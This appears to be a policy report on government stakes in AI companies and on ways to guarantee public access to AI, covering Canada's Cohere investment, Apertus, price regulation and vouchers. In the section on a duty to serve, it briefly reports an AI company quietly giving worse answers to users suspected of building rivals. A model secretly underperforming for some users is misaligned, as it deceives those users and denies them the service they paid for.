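According to R Street, research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds that state-owned companies chronically underperform and face political interference, and that both problems increase with the state's share. This does not prove that state ownership is the cause. Governments often end up owning companies that were already failing, as with Amtrak, or give state-owned companies unprofitable duties, such as delivering letters to remote villages. Low profits are also weak evidence about how a state regulates companies it owns, because a company that the state favoured could be very profitable.

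R Street offers three cases of its own:

| Company | What happened | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deutsche Telekom | The German state kept a large stake after privatisation in 1996. The company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind on broadband. | Weak regulation of a company the state partly owns |
| Airbus | After a production crisis in 2006, the French and German leaders argued over whose workers should lose their jobs. | Political interference in business decisions |
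| Renault | In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion on extra shares so that it could defeat a proposal that would have reduced its voting power. | A state protecting its own control |

Of the three, only Deutsche Telekom closely fits the worry about AI, but R Street does not compare it with privately owned telephone companies, which also lobby to protect their old networks. Airbus became Boeing's main competitor despite the interference.

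### The case for an owner who regulates

Bruenig, at the People's Policy Project, points out that some critics of public ownership expect the state to chase profit and regulate too little, while others expect it to ignore profit and interfere too much. He thinks the state's behavior depends on what the officials in charge want. The Tennessee Valley Authority makes money, for example, while the Postal Service puts other purposes first.

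Both accusations can be true of the same government because they concern different decisions. The Trump administration promoted Intel to customers and also used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep open a plant the company no longer wanted. A government that owned half of an AI company could easily delay safety rules to protect the share price and also stop the company from closing a data centre in a swing state.

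Bruenig's argument that shares can give a government finer control is stronger. A regulator usually learns about an AI model when the company submits it for testing. Directors elected by the government could hear about it during training and ask for changes before the company had spent billions. A stake without a board seat, like the one in Intel, provides none of this. The law would also have to let the directors tell regulators what they learned, because directors normally have to keep a company's secrets. A government can get much of the same information without owning shares, by requiring companies to report it.

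Private ownership does not guarantee independent regulators either. Nvidia has no government stake like Intel's, yet Lutnick promised its CEO, Jensen Huang, "really easy access to the president", according to Moore's *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (2026). Lutnick later reportedly held up enforcement action against a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. House Democrats are asking whether the Nvidia holdings of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The Commerce Department says Lutnick sold his interests and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor calls the claims inaccurate, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026).

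If the allegations are true, personal ties can weaken regulation as much as a public shareholding can, but a public stake would not remove those ties. In the example of the safety delay, private shareholders would lose $20 billion and would lobby hard against the delay. If the government took half the shares, they would lose only $10 billion and have less reason to lobby. The government would lose the other $10 billion, and the company's lobbyists could tell officials that the delay would cost the public money.

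### Safeguards

Four common safeguards each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-voting shares | The power to steer the company from inside | The whole financial incentive |
| An independent fund | Politicians' direct control of the shares | The public's interest in a high share price |
| Holdings across the whole market | Most of the reason to favour one company | An interest in rising share prices generally |
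| A ban on rescues | The government's existing authority to bail the company out | Congress's power to change its mind |

Non-voting shares are the usual compromise, but they still give the government a financial reason to regulate loosely. A government with a 50% non-voting stake still loses $10 billion from the safety delay. Latitude Media gives the example of rules for connecting data centres to the electricity grid. Federal regulators were considering a faster route for data centres that agreed to cut their use when the grid was under stress, and deciding how much of the cost of grid upgrades such large users should pay. A government with AI shares would gain if the faster route had easy terms and data centres paid little for upgrades, whether or not its shares carried votes.

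An independent fund would somewhat reduce the president's control over the shares. Norway has one ministry manage its Equinor shares and another regulate the oil industry, and the OECD's guidelines recommend this kind of separation. A U.S. president who can remove the fund's managers could still pressure them. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests on the podcast that a fund somewhat insulated from politics might hold the government's stakes, but adds that this may be too much to ask. Voters could also still want larger payments, even if the managers were fully independent.

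Spreading the holdings does the most to change the incentive itself. In the example, a government with half of every AI company loses $2 billion from the delay instead of $10 billion, because its other shares rise. But it would then gain from weaker competition among those companies, as with the Sanders fund. A fund that owns part of every industry avoids most of that problem and also bears some of the harm the delay would prevent. If it holds 5% of all listed companies, and half of the $6 billion of harm would fall on banks, hospital chains and other businesses in its portfolio, the delay costs it $200 million on AI shares but saves it $150 million elsewhere. However, the public would own much less of AI for the same money.

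A ban on rescues would matter most if a large AI company were close to failing. Lenders who expect the government to protect its shares will lend to the company more cheaply than to a rival. But governments also rescue companies they don't own. The United States came to own about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG by rescuing them during the financial crisis, and Fortune puts the government's loss on GM at roughly $10 billion. Congress approved those rescues, and a future Congress could repeal a ban just as quickly. Lenders would find the ban more believable if the government also had a plan to keep a bankrupt company's models running for the hospitals and agencies that relied on them.

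A government can end the conflict completely by selling its shares. The US government had sold its AIG shares by about 2012 and its GM shares by about 2013. The Intel agreement barred any sale for a year and now allows only sales spread among many buyers. Hillman thinks officials are giving very little thought to how they will exit such investments. A fixed date for selling would help with a temporary stake like the one in GM, but it would defeat the purpose of a fund meant to give the public a lasting share of AI's profits.

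## Government stakes in AI companies outside the United States

Canada agreed to buy shares in an AI company while American politicians were debating whether to do the same. On October 29, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion) in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses and governments. BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) calls it probably the largest federal investment ever in the shares of one private technology company.

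Canada will pay for its shares in Cohere, whereas OpenAI offered to give the US government a 5% stake for nothing. Canada's investment is part of a fundraising round that Cohere hopes will reach C$7 billion (Cohere, 2026). The other investors include Nvidia and Schwarz Group, a German retailer that is leading the round.

### What Canada gets for its money

*Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state company, negotiated the deal and declined to disclose the terms. But the size of the stake can be estimated from two valuations of Cohere in *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). The company's figure is C$35.7 billion, and Bloomberg's is US$20.5 billion before the new money. These match if the company's figure includes the full C$7 billion of new money, in which case Canada's C$1.6 billion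 would buy about 4.5% of Cohere.

The company's promises come from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

| Subject | Public terms |
| --- | --- |
| Payment | Up to C$1.6 billion, in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress |
| Votes, board seats and vetoes | None published |
| Jobs | At least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030 |
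| Computing | At least C$1.7 billion of additional infrastructure in Canada by 2030 |
| Location | Cohere stays incorporated and headquartered in Canada |
| Safety | Cohere keeps working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Access | No published duty to serve anyone or to limit prices |

Cohere has a larger plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). However, the company could drop this plan more easily than it could a condition of the investment.

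A government might buy shares to earn a return, to depend less on other countries, or to influence what a company builds. A stake can serve one of these aims well and the others badly. Carney's government has mostly cited the first two.

### Return or independence

Cohere is a reasonable bet as an investment. The company told Dina's publication that its annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 165% in a year. If the government borrows at 4%, its shares have to gain 48% in ten years to break even. Cohere would then have to be worth about C$53 billion, or C$66 billion if later share sales diluted Canada's stake by a fifth. But the investment comes to only about C$39 per Canadian, so even if the shares tripled in value, the gain would be less than C$80 per person.

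An earlier deal shows how a government can miss out on gains by not taking shares. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) agreed to put up to C$240 million into a computing project for Cohere, and an official database lists the funding under *Grants and Contributions*. Six months later, a funding round that included the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada valued Cohere at about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Shares bought with the C$240 million at that valuation would have been worth up to C$700 million by October 2026.

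Carney said the new investment was on a "commercial basis", BetaKit reported in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, asked why the government was needed, since good terms should have attracted enough private money from Canada's large pension plans. The better answer is that the government wanted promises about jobs and headquarters, which are worth nothing to a private investor. It is also possible that private investors would not have paid this much, in which case Canada may have overpaid.

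Those promises serve the aim of independence. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wants to give Canadian AI companies reasons to stay, after the chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent were lost to foreign buyers or moved to the United States. Because the government is paying in stages, it can withhold the next payment if Cohere breaks its promises. After the last payment it will need some other penalty, and nobody outside the deal knows whether the contract includes one. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, has asked what would happen if Cohere were bought.

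Canadian law lets the government block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, whether or not it owns shares in the company. The government cannot stop researchers from taking jobs in California, even as a shareholder. The government's stake in Cohere therefore helps mainly by giving the company enough money to grow in Canada.

Canada has a good reason to want a supplier of its own. When the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Canadians lost access too. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own systems, so the US government could not easily cut them off with a letter. But this protection comes from buying the product, which a German bank can do as easily as a Canadian one. Cohere also relies on American chip designers such as Nvidia, so the United States could still slow it down by restricting its supply of chips.

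The best AI still comes from American companies, so Canada does not get it from Cohere either. In November, Anthropic alone raised more than 20 times what Cohere was seeking.

The stake is probably least useful as a way to influence the technology. A 4.5% holding with ordinary votes could not elect a director if the other shareholders were opposed. The government may have negotiated a board seat or a veto, but it has not disclosed one, so Canadians cannot judge how well it uses any such power. Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada told Soltys's publication that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". The government could probably influence Cohere more as a customer than as a shareholder, by paying for the features it wants.

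Canada is likely to take more stakes. Its government said in June that it would invest in "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). It is also planning a C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund, and BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026) reports that the finance minister expects the state to make more investments of this kind.

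### Smaller bets in Britain and India

The British government has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI fund, which backs British AI companies with investment and computing power. The whole fund would buy about 0.04% of Anthropic at its November valuation. It could buy a meaningful share of a start-up, so it is better suited to helping new companies than to owning frontier AI.

Google's purchase of DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI company, shows the limits of a small government stake. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and DeepMind now develops Google's Gemini models. A 5% public stake would have earned £20 million but would not have stopped the sale, so a veto would have been worth much more. Since 2022, ministers have been able to block such a purchase on national security grounds without owning any shares.

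India has mainly contributed computing power. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. The government will reportedly receive shares in return for some of this support.

When a government exchanges computing for shares, it is hard to tell whether the public got a fair price, because whoever sets the hourly price of the computing also decides the size of the stake. Six months on 4,096 chips is about 18 million chip-hours. Suppose Sarvam was worth $200 million beforehand and all of the computing counted as payment for shares. The government would get about 8% of the company at $1 per chip-hour and about 15% at $2.

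The Indian approach suits its aim quite well. India wants models that work in its many languages, and foreign companies have less reason to perfect such models. The computing India provides helps Sarvam build them even if the shares never make money, and the shares let taxpayers recover some of the cost if the company succeeds. The weak point is access, because the government's stake would not oblige Sarvam to offer schools or courts a good price.

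### Gulf money in American laboratories

Gulf governments have bought stakes in the leading American AI companies instead of relying on their own. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a September 2025 fundraising round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. By the share sale in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about eight times as much, although dilution makes the gain on each share somewhat smaller.

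These stakes are the most successful in this comparison if the aim was a return. They give the Gulf states much less control, because Anthropic's special shares keep power with its founders and trust. In a July 2025 message to staff that *Wired* published, Dario Amodei said that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators. He disliked this but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

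Investors with limited voting rights can still have influence, even if they cannot vote out any directors. A company that expects to need another $10 billion next year has a reason to keep its investors happy. This influence is greatest when other investors are scarce, so Anthropic's stock market listing has probably weakened it.

In a separate deal in 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of its first users. The Emirates offered money, land and electricity, but the campus needs American chips, which the United States can refuse to export. The deal therefore gives the Emirates access to more computing but leaves them dependent on the United States.

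### China's state venture funds

China's national and local governments run venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared these funds with private ones and found that government funds invested across more of the country. They also chose companies with weaker early signs of success, but those companies then tended to improve. Of the firms that received both kinds of funding, 71% got the government money first.

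One interpretation is that government investment acts as a recommendation. A private investor in Shanghai may know little about a start-up in a distant province, but the start-up's local government knows more. If officials invest, the private investor learns that the company is probably real and has political support. Private funds were especially likely to invest after a company's home-town government had invested in it directly, which is consistent with this interpretation.

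The 71% figure alone is weaker evidence, because it leaves out every firm that only the government or only private investors backed. Suppose government funds back 1,000 firms and private investors later join 71 of them, while another 29 firms get private money first and government money later. The figure would still be 71%, even though 93% of those 1,000 firms never attracted private investors. Government funds may also come first simply because they invest in younger companies.

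DeepSeek, China's best-known AI success, did not need state venture money. It made its breakthrough in January 2025 with money from the hedge fund that founded it. China's state funds therefore seem better suited to spreading AI companies around the country than to picking the winner.

The Chinese government has a cheaper way to gain influence over a company. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. It reportedly paid about $300,000 and received one of three board seats. The stake hardly matters as an investment, but it lets a government representative take part in the board's decisions. Canada is putting thousands of times as much into Cohere, and no published terms give it a similar right.

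### What people in other countries could claim

Most countries have no domestic frontier AI company in which their government could buy a stake. If the American public owned half of the leading companies through a fund, as Sanders proposes, people in other countries would receive nothing from it. They also helped write the training data, and that is not their only claim to a share of the returns.

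One argument for giving people outside the United States a share of AI profits is that some of them are customers. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in profit, $6 billion of it from users abroad. An American public fund with half the shares would have a claim to $5 billion, including $3 billion from those users. But a Kenyan accountant who pays $20 for work worth $200 already benefits from the purchase, and does not obviously deserve a dividend too. The argument is stronger when the company has no competitors and can charge $190 for the same work.

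People who lose their jobs have a better claim. The Philippines has about 1.8 million workers in call centres and similar businesses, many of which serve American customers. If AI replaces them, an American fund could help a call-centre worker in Ohio, but not one in Manila who lost the same job to the same model. The Philippine government would also lose the tax those workers paid, just when they needed its help.

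A defender of national ownership could reply that governments owe more to their own citizens, who will also have to pay if the investment fails. That is a good reason to give Americans more of the money, but not to exclude everyone else, especially if Americans received their shares for free.

### National companies, foreign shares and taxes

A country could build up its own company, as Canada is doing, but this is expensive, and even a large economy may not manage it alone. Germany had high hopes for Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, but Cohere is now absorbing it. The combined company has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada. Carney wants middle-sized powers to work together so that they depend less on the United States, and Schwarz Group's investment gives German business a large interest in the combined company. But German citizens will now depend on a Canadian company that has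 made its published promises to Canada.

Governments can buy shares in leading AI companies more simply now that Anthropic is publicly traded, but the countries with the least protection against AI's effects are also the least able to buy a share of its profits. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can easily afford to invest. For Liberia, a 1% stake in Anthropic, at about $15 billion, would cost roughly three times its annual GDP.

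In principle, any government can tax what foreign AI companies sell to its residents. Canada planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue, then dropped it in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Smaller economies that rely on American trade would probably also give in to such pressure.

### Contracts and an international fund

A contract for access would help a country that mainly wants to use AI. It might guarantee a hospital system a set amount of computing at a fixed price for ten years. But the supplier's government can override the contract, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. India did the same with Covid-19 vaccines in spring 2021, when it restricted exports so that it could vaccinate its own people. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had ordered hundreds of millions of doses from an Indian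 manufacturer, and those deliveries stalled for months.

An international fund could hold shares on everyone's behalf. If it owned 5% of every company covered by the Sanders bill, at the generous valuation from Sanders's office, and paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute $35 billion annually. That is about $4 for each person in the world. If the money went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $44, or at least two weeks' income. A fund this size could not replace lost wages in Manila, but it could do a lot of good for the poorest people.

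Such a fund would need managers whom both rich and poor countries trusted, a way to pay people whose own governments might keep the money, and someone to give it the shares. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to share the proceeds. The United States never ratified it, and no commercial mining had begun by 2025, so the authority had no mining proceeds to share. AI companies, by contrast, are already worth trillions, but Congress would have to send abroad money that could have gone to American voters. A company could donate shares without waiting for Congress if its shareholders agreed.

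## Guaranteeing access without owning the companies

Most people would get more from a good AI model than from a few dollars a year in dividends. A government could therefore leave the companies' ownership unchanged and make sure everyone can use their models. Nathan Sanders and Schneier favor something close to this over Senator Sanders's fund. They would share the money through taxes and set up a public AI service to influence how the technology develops. OpenAI, which would rather stay private, also wants governments to treat access to AI as a right.

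### What a government could guarantee

The most modest guarantee is access to a model good enough to translate a hospital letter or explain a tenancy agreement. Companies already offer free models that can do this, but they can cut back that access whenever they like. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's attorney has used AI to draft an eviction notice, and her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. To help Maria, a guarantee would have to specify how much use she gets.

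A government could instead guarantee access to the best model on sale. That would cost much more, since Claude Opus 5.5 was about eight times as expensive per task as GPT-6.1 Sol in October. It would also not cover the models that companies keep for themselves.

A government could instead guarantee computing power and let people run whatever they like on it. This suits a university laboratory that wants to train a model or study how one works internally. Maria would have little use for computing power unless somebody also gave her a model and the software to use it.

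No government could promise unlimited use. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, point out that AI relies on finite and unevenly distributed energy, networks and computing. Any guarantee therefore needs a way to ration use. Four mechanisms have serious support:

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who runs it | Who sets the price | Who sets the quality |
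| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public option | Taxpayers, plus any user fees | A public body or its contractor | The government | The public body, within its budget |
| Duty to serve | Customers | Private companies | A regulator | The companies, above any legal minimum |
| Vouchers or a computing allowance | Taxpayers, or a levy on AI companies | Private companies | The companies, unless the government negotiates a bulk price | The companies, above any standard for taking part |
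| Public research computing | Taxpayers and companies that donate computing | Universities and public laboratories | Usually free to researchers who get an allocation | Researchers, who choose what to run |

### A public option

A public option is a publicly run AI service that competes with private ones. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it could be a national agency, like a health service, or a group of library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* compares it to the postal service. Private companies would stay in business, but they would have to match or beat the public service's price, quality and ethical standards.

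A free public model would lower the price of the best private model only if it gave customers a better deal than private rivals already do. In the earlier example, a private rival left the accounting firm $7 ahead, so the owner of the best model could charge at most $3 for work worth $10. If a public model did work worth $6 for free, using it would leave the firm only $6 ahead. The firm would ignore it, and the price of the best model would stay at $3. The price would fall only if the public model's free work were worth more than $7.

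In late 2026, private rivals and downloadable models already kept most prices down, so a public option would probably have had little effect on prices. It would be more valuable as insurance against losing that competition. If the private rival disappeared, the owner of the best model could charge the firm up to $10 without a free public model, but no more than $4 with one.

There are other reasons to build a public model. The Schneier on Security essay calls for public debate over whether to train on copyrighted books, who gets priority when computing power is short, and when police may use the model. Vincent and colleagues add that a government learns things from building AI that it can't learn from regulating it. That experience would have been useful in June, when officials had to judge how serious Fable's weakness was.

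Vincent and colleagues see the main danger as a public model becoming irrelevant because it isn't good, or at least competitive. Taxpayers would then be paying for a service that people were entitled to use but didn't want.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest towards a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It is fully open, so anyone can download the weights and inspect the training data and code.

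Apertus was cheap by the industry's standards. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops it, began with more than 10 million hours of chip time, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. It also got CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, the chip time and funding together come to roughly $45 million, about what OpenAI lost every seven hours in its latest quarter. This total excludes donations and later grants of computing.

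The low budget has limited Apertus's performance. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The largest version trails open models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can handle images and audio. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering residents' questions, still found that it strayed too far from its sources, and has not used it for clients.

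Apertus has done better where customers care about privacy and languages. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) describes a Basel news site that runs Apertus in its own newsroom to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

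Swissinfo reports more than four million total downloads, but this is weak evidence of use because the same person or program can download a model many times. The project's community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. These numbers are respectable for a young public project but tiny compared with ChatGPT's use.

Apertus is not really a public option yet, because no public body has to provide ordinary citizens with a working assistant. CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics. Others can use the model through the Public AI Inference Utility, as Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025) announced at launch, or through chatbots that other organisations build on it. Petersen writes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL neither operates Current AI's chatbot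 nor manages its users' data. The developers say they are not trying to compete with frontier models, so Apertus cannot show whether a competitive public model would lower private prices.

Other governments have also focused on languages that American companies neglect. Spain's ALIA models, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates, cover Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as Spanish. Singapore announced a S$70 million language-model programme in 2023. Its SEA-LION project adapts existing models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages, which is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch.

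### Whether public bodies can keep up

Critics doubt that a public body could hire the people needed to build a good model. Meta has offered individual researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars, so the whole four-year Swiss grant might pay for only one of them. Apertus shows that professors and research scientists will build a large model for much less pay, but not that they can build one near the frontier.

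A government could avoid much of this problem by hosting somebody else's model. Vincent and colleagues allow for public services that run private or open-source models. For example, a US agency could offer Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the best closed models in December. The agency would still need engineers to keep the service running, but they are easier to find than people who can invent a better model.

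Hosting would still cost a lot if people used the service heavily. If each of roughly 270 million American adults gave it one hard task a week, at the October GPT-6.1 Sol price of $1.27 per task, the bill would be about $18 billion a year. The government would also depend on companies continuing to release good open models. A sensible compromise might be to host the best open model and pay a smaller team to maintain the ability to train one.

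Some of the quality gap comes from rules the Swiss chose. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open project probably can't use some data, which hurts performance. A public body that wants to respect copyright and show its sources will probably have to accept a somewhat weaker model than a company that does neither.

A public model with few users also gets little feedback on its mistakes. As a partial solution, the Apertus team will receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). More computing power would also help, but Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public supply, which other scientists want to use too.

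Privacy may be a harder problem. A service open to everyone will attract some criminals. Vincent and colleagues would rather prevent misuse by controlling how a model is made than by monitoring what people do with it. But a model that can help a hospital find security holes can also help a thief find them, so the operator would have to watch for suspicious requests. Many people would not want a government agency reading their questions about an illness or a visa. An independent operator, or software that runs on people's own machines, would reduce the problem.

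### A duty to serve at a fair price

An electricity company usually has to serve everyone in its area on published terms, and a commission approves its prices. Schneier and Sanders's takeover plan would treat AI computing the same way, but a legislature could impose similar duties on private AI companies without taking them over.

US law has long allowed governments to regulate the prices that private companies charge. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld price limits on grain warehouses that farmers could hardly avoid. But in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), it held that regulated prices should leave a company able to attract capital, so a regulator could not simply limit OpenAI's prices to the cost of running its models.

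To see why, suppose a company spends $3 billion training a model that lasts a year, and then $2 on each task it performs. At a price of p dollars, customers buy

q = (10 − p)/4

billion tasks a year. After running costs, the company has (p − 2) × q left to pay for training. The last column shows how much the work is worth to customers beyond what they pay.

| Price per task | Tasks a year | Left after running costs | Left after training | Customers' gain |
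| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | 1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $5 | 1.25 billion | $3.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $4 | 1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| $3 | 1.75 billion | $1.75 billion | −$1.25 billion | $6.1 billion |
| $2 | 2.0 billion | 0 | −$3.0 billion | $8.0 billion |

Without competitors or a cap, the company would charge $6, the most profitable price. If a regulator capped the price at $4, the company would still recover its training costs, while customers would buy 50% more and their gain would more than double. At $3, customers would gain even more this year, but the company would lose $1.25 billion and have no reason to train a successor.

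The right cap also depends on how much the next model will cost to train, which isn't yet known. If it costs $3.75 billion and demand stays the same, the cap has to rise to $5. If it costs $4 billion, only the original $6 will cover it. The company has an incentive to claim that the cost will be high, and the regulator has little to check that claim against.

A government could avoid the trade-off by paying for the training itself and charging users only the $2 running cost. Customers would gain $8 billion and taxpayers would spend $3 billion, a net gain of $5 billion. That is more than the $4.5 billion from the $4 cap, though it doesn't count any harm from the extra taxes. This is the best economic argument for public money in AI, but it works only if the publicly funded model is as good as the private one.

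Real prices would also move too fast for a commission that takes months to decide a case. Mozilla estimates that the price of using models as good as GPT-4 fell sixtyfold over 45 months, or about threefold a year. At that rate, a cap set at the market price in January would be about three times the market price by the end of December.

A cap on the price per token would also fail to guarantee quality. Kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, but a token from a weak model is worth much less than one from a strong model. A company subject to the cap could serve a cheaper model under the same name, or one that used more tokens to reach the same answer.

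A lighter duty would leave prices alone but require companies to publish their terms, treat similar customers alike and give notice before withdrawing a model. It would have ruled out Anthropic's policy of quietly giving worse answers to users who seemed to be building rival systems. A company would still need to refuse dangerous customers, but the rules could require it to explain why and allow an appeal. As long as competition keeps prices low, this is probably the most useful part of utility regulation to copy.

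### Vouchers for AI

Vouchers let people choose a private service at public expense. Under Frazier's plan, Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified companies. Recipients would get a monthly allowance to spend with any of these companies, on legal help, translation or anything else. Because recipients could switch companies each month, the companies would have to compete for them.

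Frazier suggests paying for this with either a levy on the revenue of large AI companies or money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access, but neither would buy much. A $20 monthly subscription for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year at retail prices, well above OpenAI's annualised revenue. The Universal Service Fund spends around $8 billion a year. If Congress diverted all of it, rural schools would lose their help with broadband, and each American would get about $2 a month.

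At October's prices, $2 would pay for one of Artificial Analysis' test tasks on GPT-6.1 Sol, and $20 would pay for about 15. On Claude Opus 5.5, $20 would not quite pay for two. Those tasks are hard, and everyday questions cost far less, so $2 might be enough for someone who wants a recipe or a short translation. It would cover little of the work on Maria's case. A cheaper scheme could give larger allowances to the people who need them most, such as tenants facing eviction.

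Whether the allowance is set in dollars or tokens also matters. If prices keep falling, a $20 voucher will buy more usage of the same quality every year. A fixed number of tokens would protect people from price rises by shifting that risk to the government. OpenAI's price per token for its top model rose two and a half times between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Certification would also let officials drop a company for political reasons, much as the Defense Department tried to keep Anthropic out of government contracts. Frazier wants the vouchers to work with any certified provider, but that protects users only if companies can challenge a refusal of certification in court.

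### Universal basic compute

In 2024, Sam Altman suggested a different kind of allowance, universal basic compute. Everyone would get a share of the computing power used to run a future model, which he called GPT-7. People could use their share, sell it or donate it, for instance to cancer research.

Because people could sell their slices of computing, universal basic compute is between a voucher and a basic income. Someone behind on the rent would probably sell their slice for whatever computing was worth that month. Competition among data centres would help people who used their slices but hurt those who sold them. A ban on sales would ensure that everyone kept their slice, but it would waste the slices of people who had no use for them.

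Frazier objects that a single private company would control the model behind everyone's allowance. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-7 or changed its rules, every citizen's allowance would change too. An allowance of general computing, which people could use for any company's model, would avoid this. Somebody would still have to pay for the data centres, and Altman's suggestion does not specify who.

### Malta's free subscriptions

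Malta has come closest to a national voucher. Since May 2026, residents aged 14 and over who complete a two-hour online course have been able to choose a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reported that more than 29,000 people registered and started the course within seven weeks. About 32,000 had finished it, according to Illum's later report, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*.

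That is about one in 18 of the country's 574,000 residents, a quick start for a scheme that requires an AI course first. But the people who sign up are probably not those most likely to be left behind.

At the retail price of $240 a year, 32,000 subscriptions would cost $7.7 million. The price Malta actually pays is secret, so taxpayers can't tell whether they got a bulk discount. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information, though he offered to show it to an opposition MP in confidence.

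Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* asks what happens in the second year, when the government could keep paying, or people could pay for themselves or go back to the free version. It quotes the AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, who compares the scheme to the free credits that Amazon and Microsoft used to win cloud customers they later kept. The choice of two products helps a little, but a monthly voucher like Frazier's would give people a better chance to leave.

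Other countries are trying narrower schemes than Malta's. Malaysia is offering free subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). Estonia chose secondary-school students for its scheme, and its education minister strengthened the country's negotiating position by opening talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Emerging Europe estimates that copying Malta's scheme for everyone in Britain would cost the country more than £10 billion a year at retail prices.

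### Public computing for researchers

Researchers often need more access to a model than a chatbot provides. Testing whether a model hides its reasoning, for example, may require running it thousands of times and examining its weights. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing, data and models for this kind of work. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported over 800 projects, according to the National Science Foundation, the government agency that runs it.

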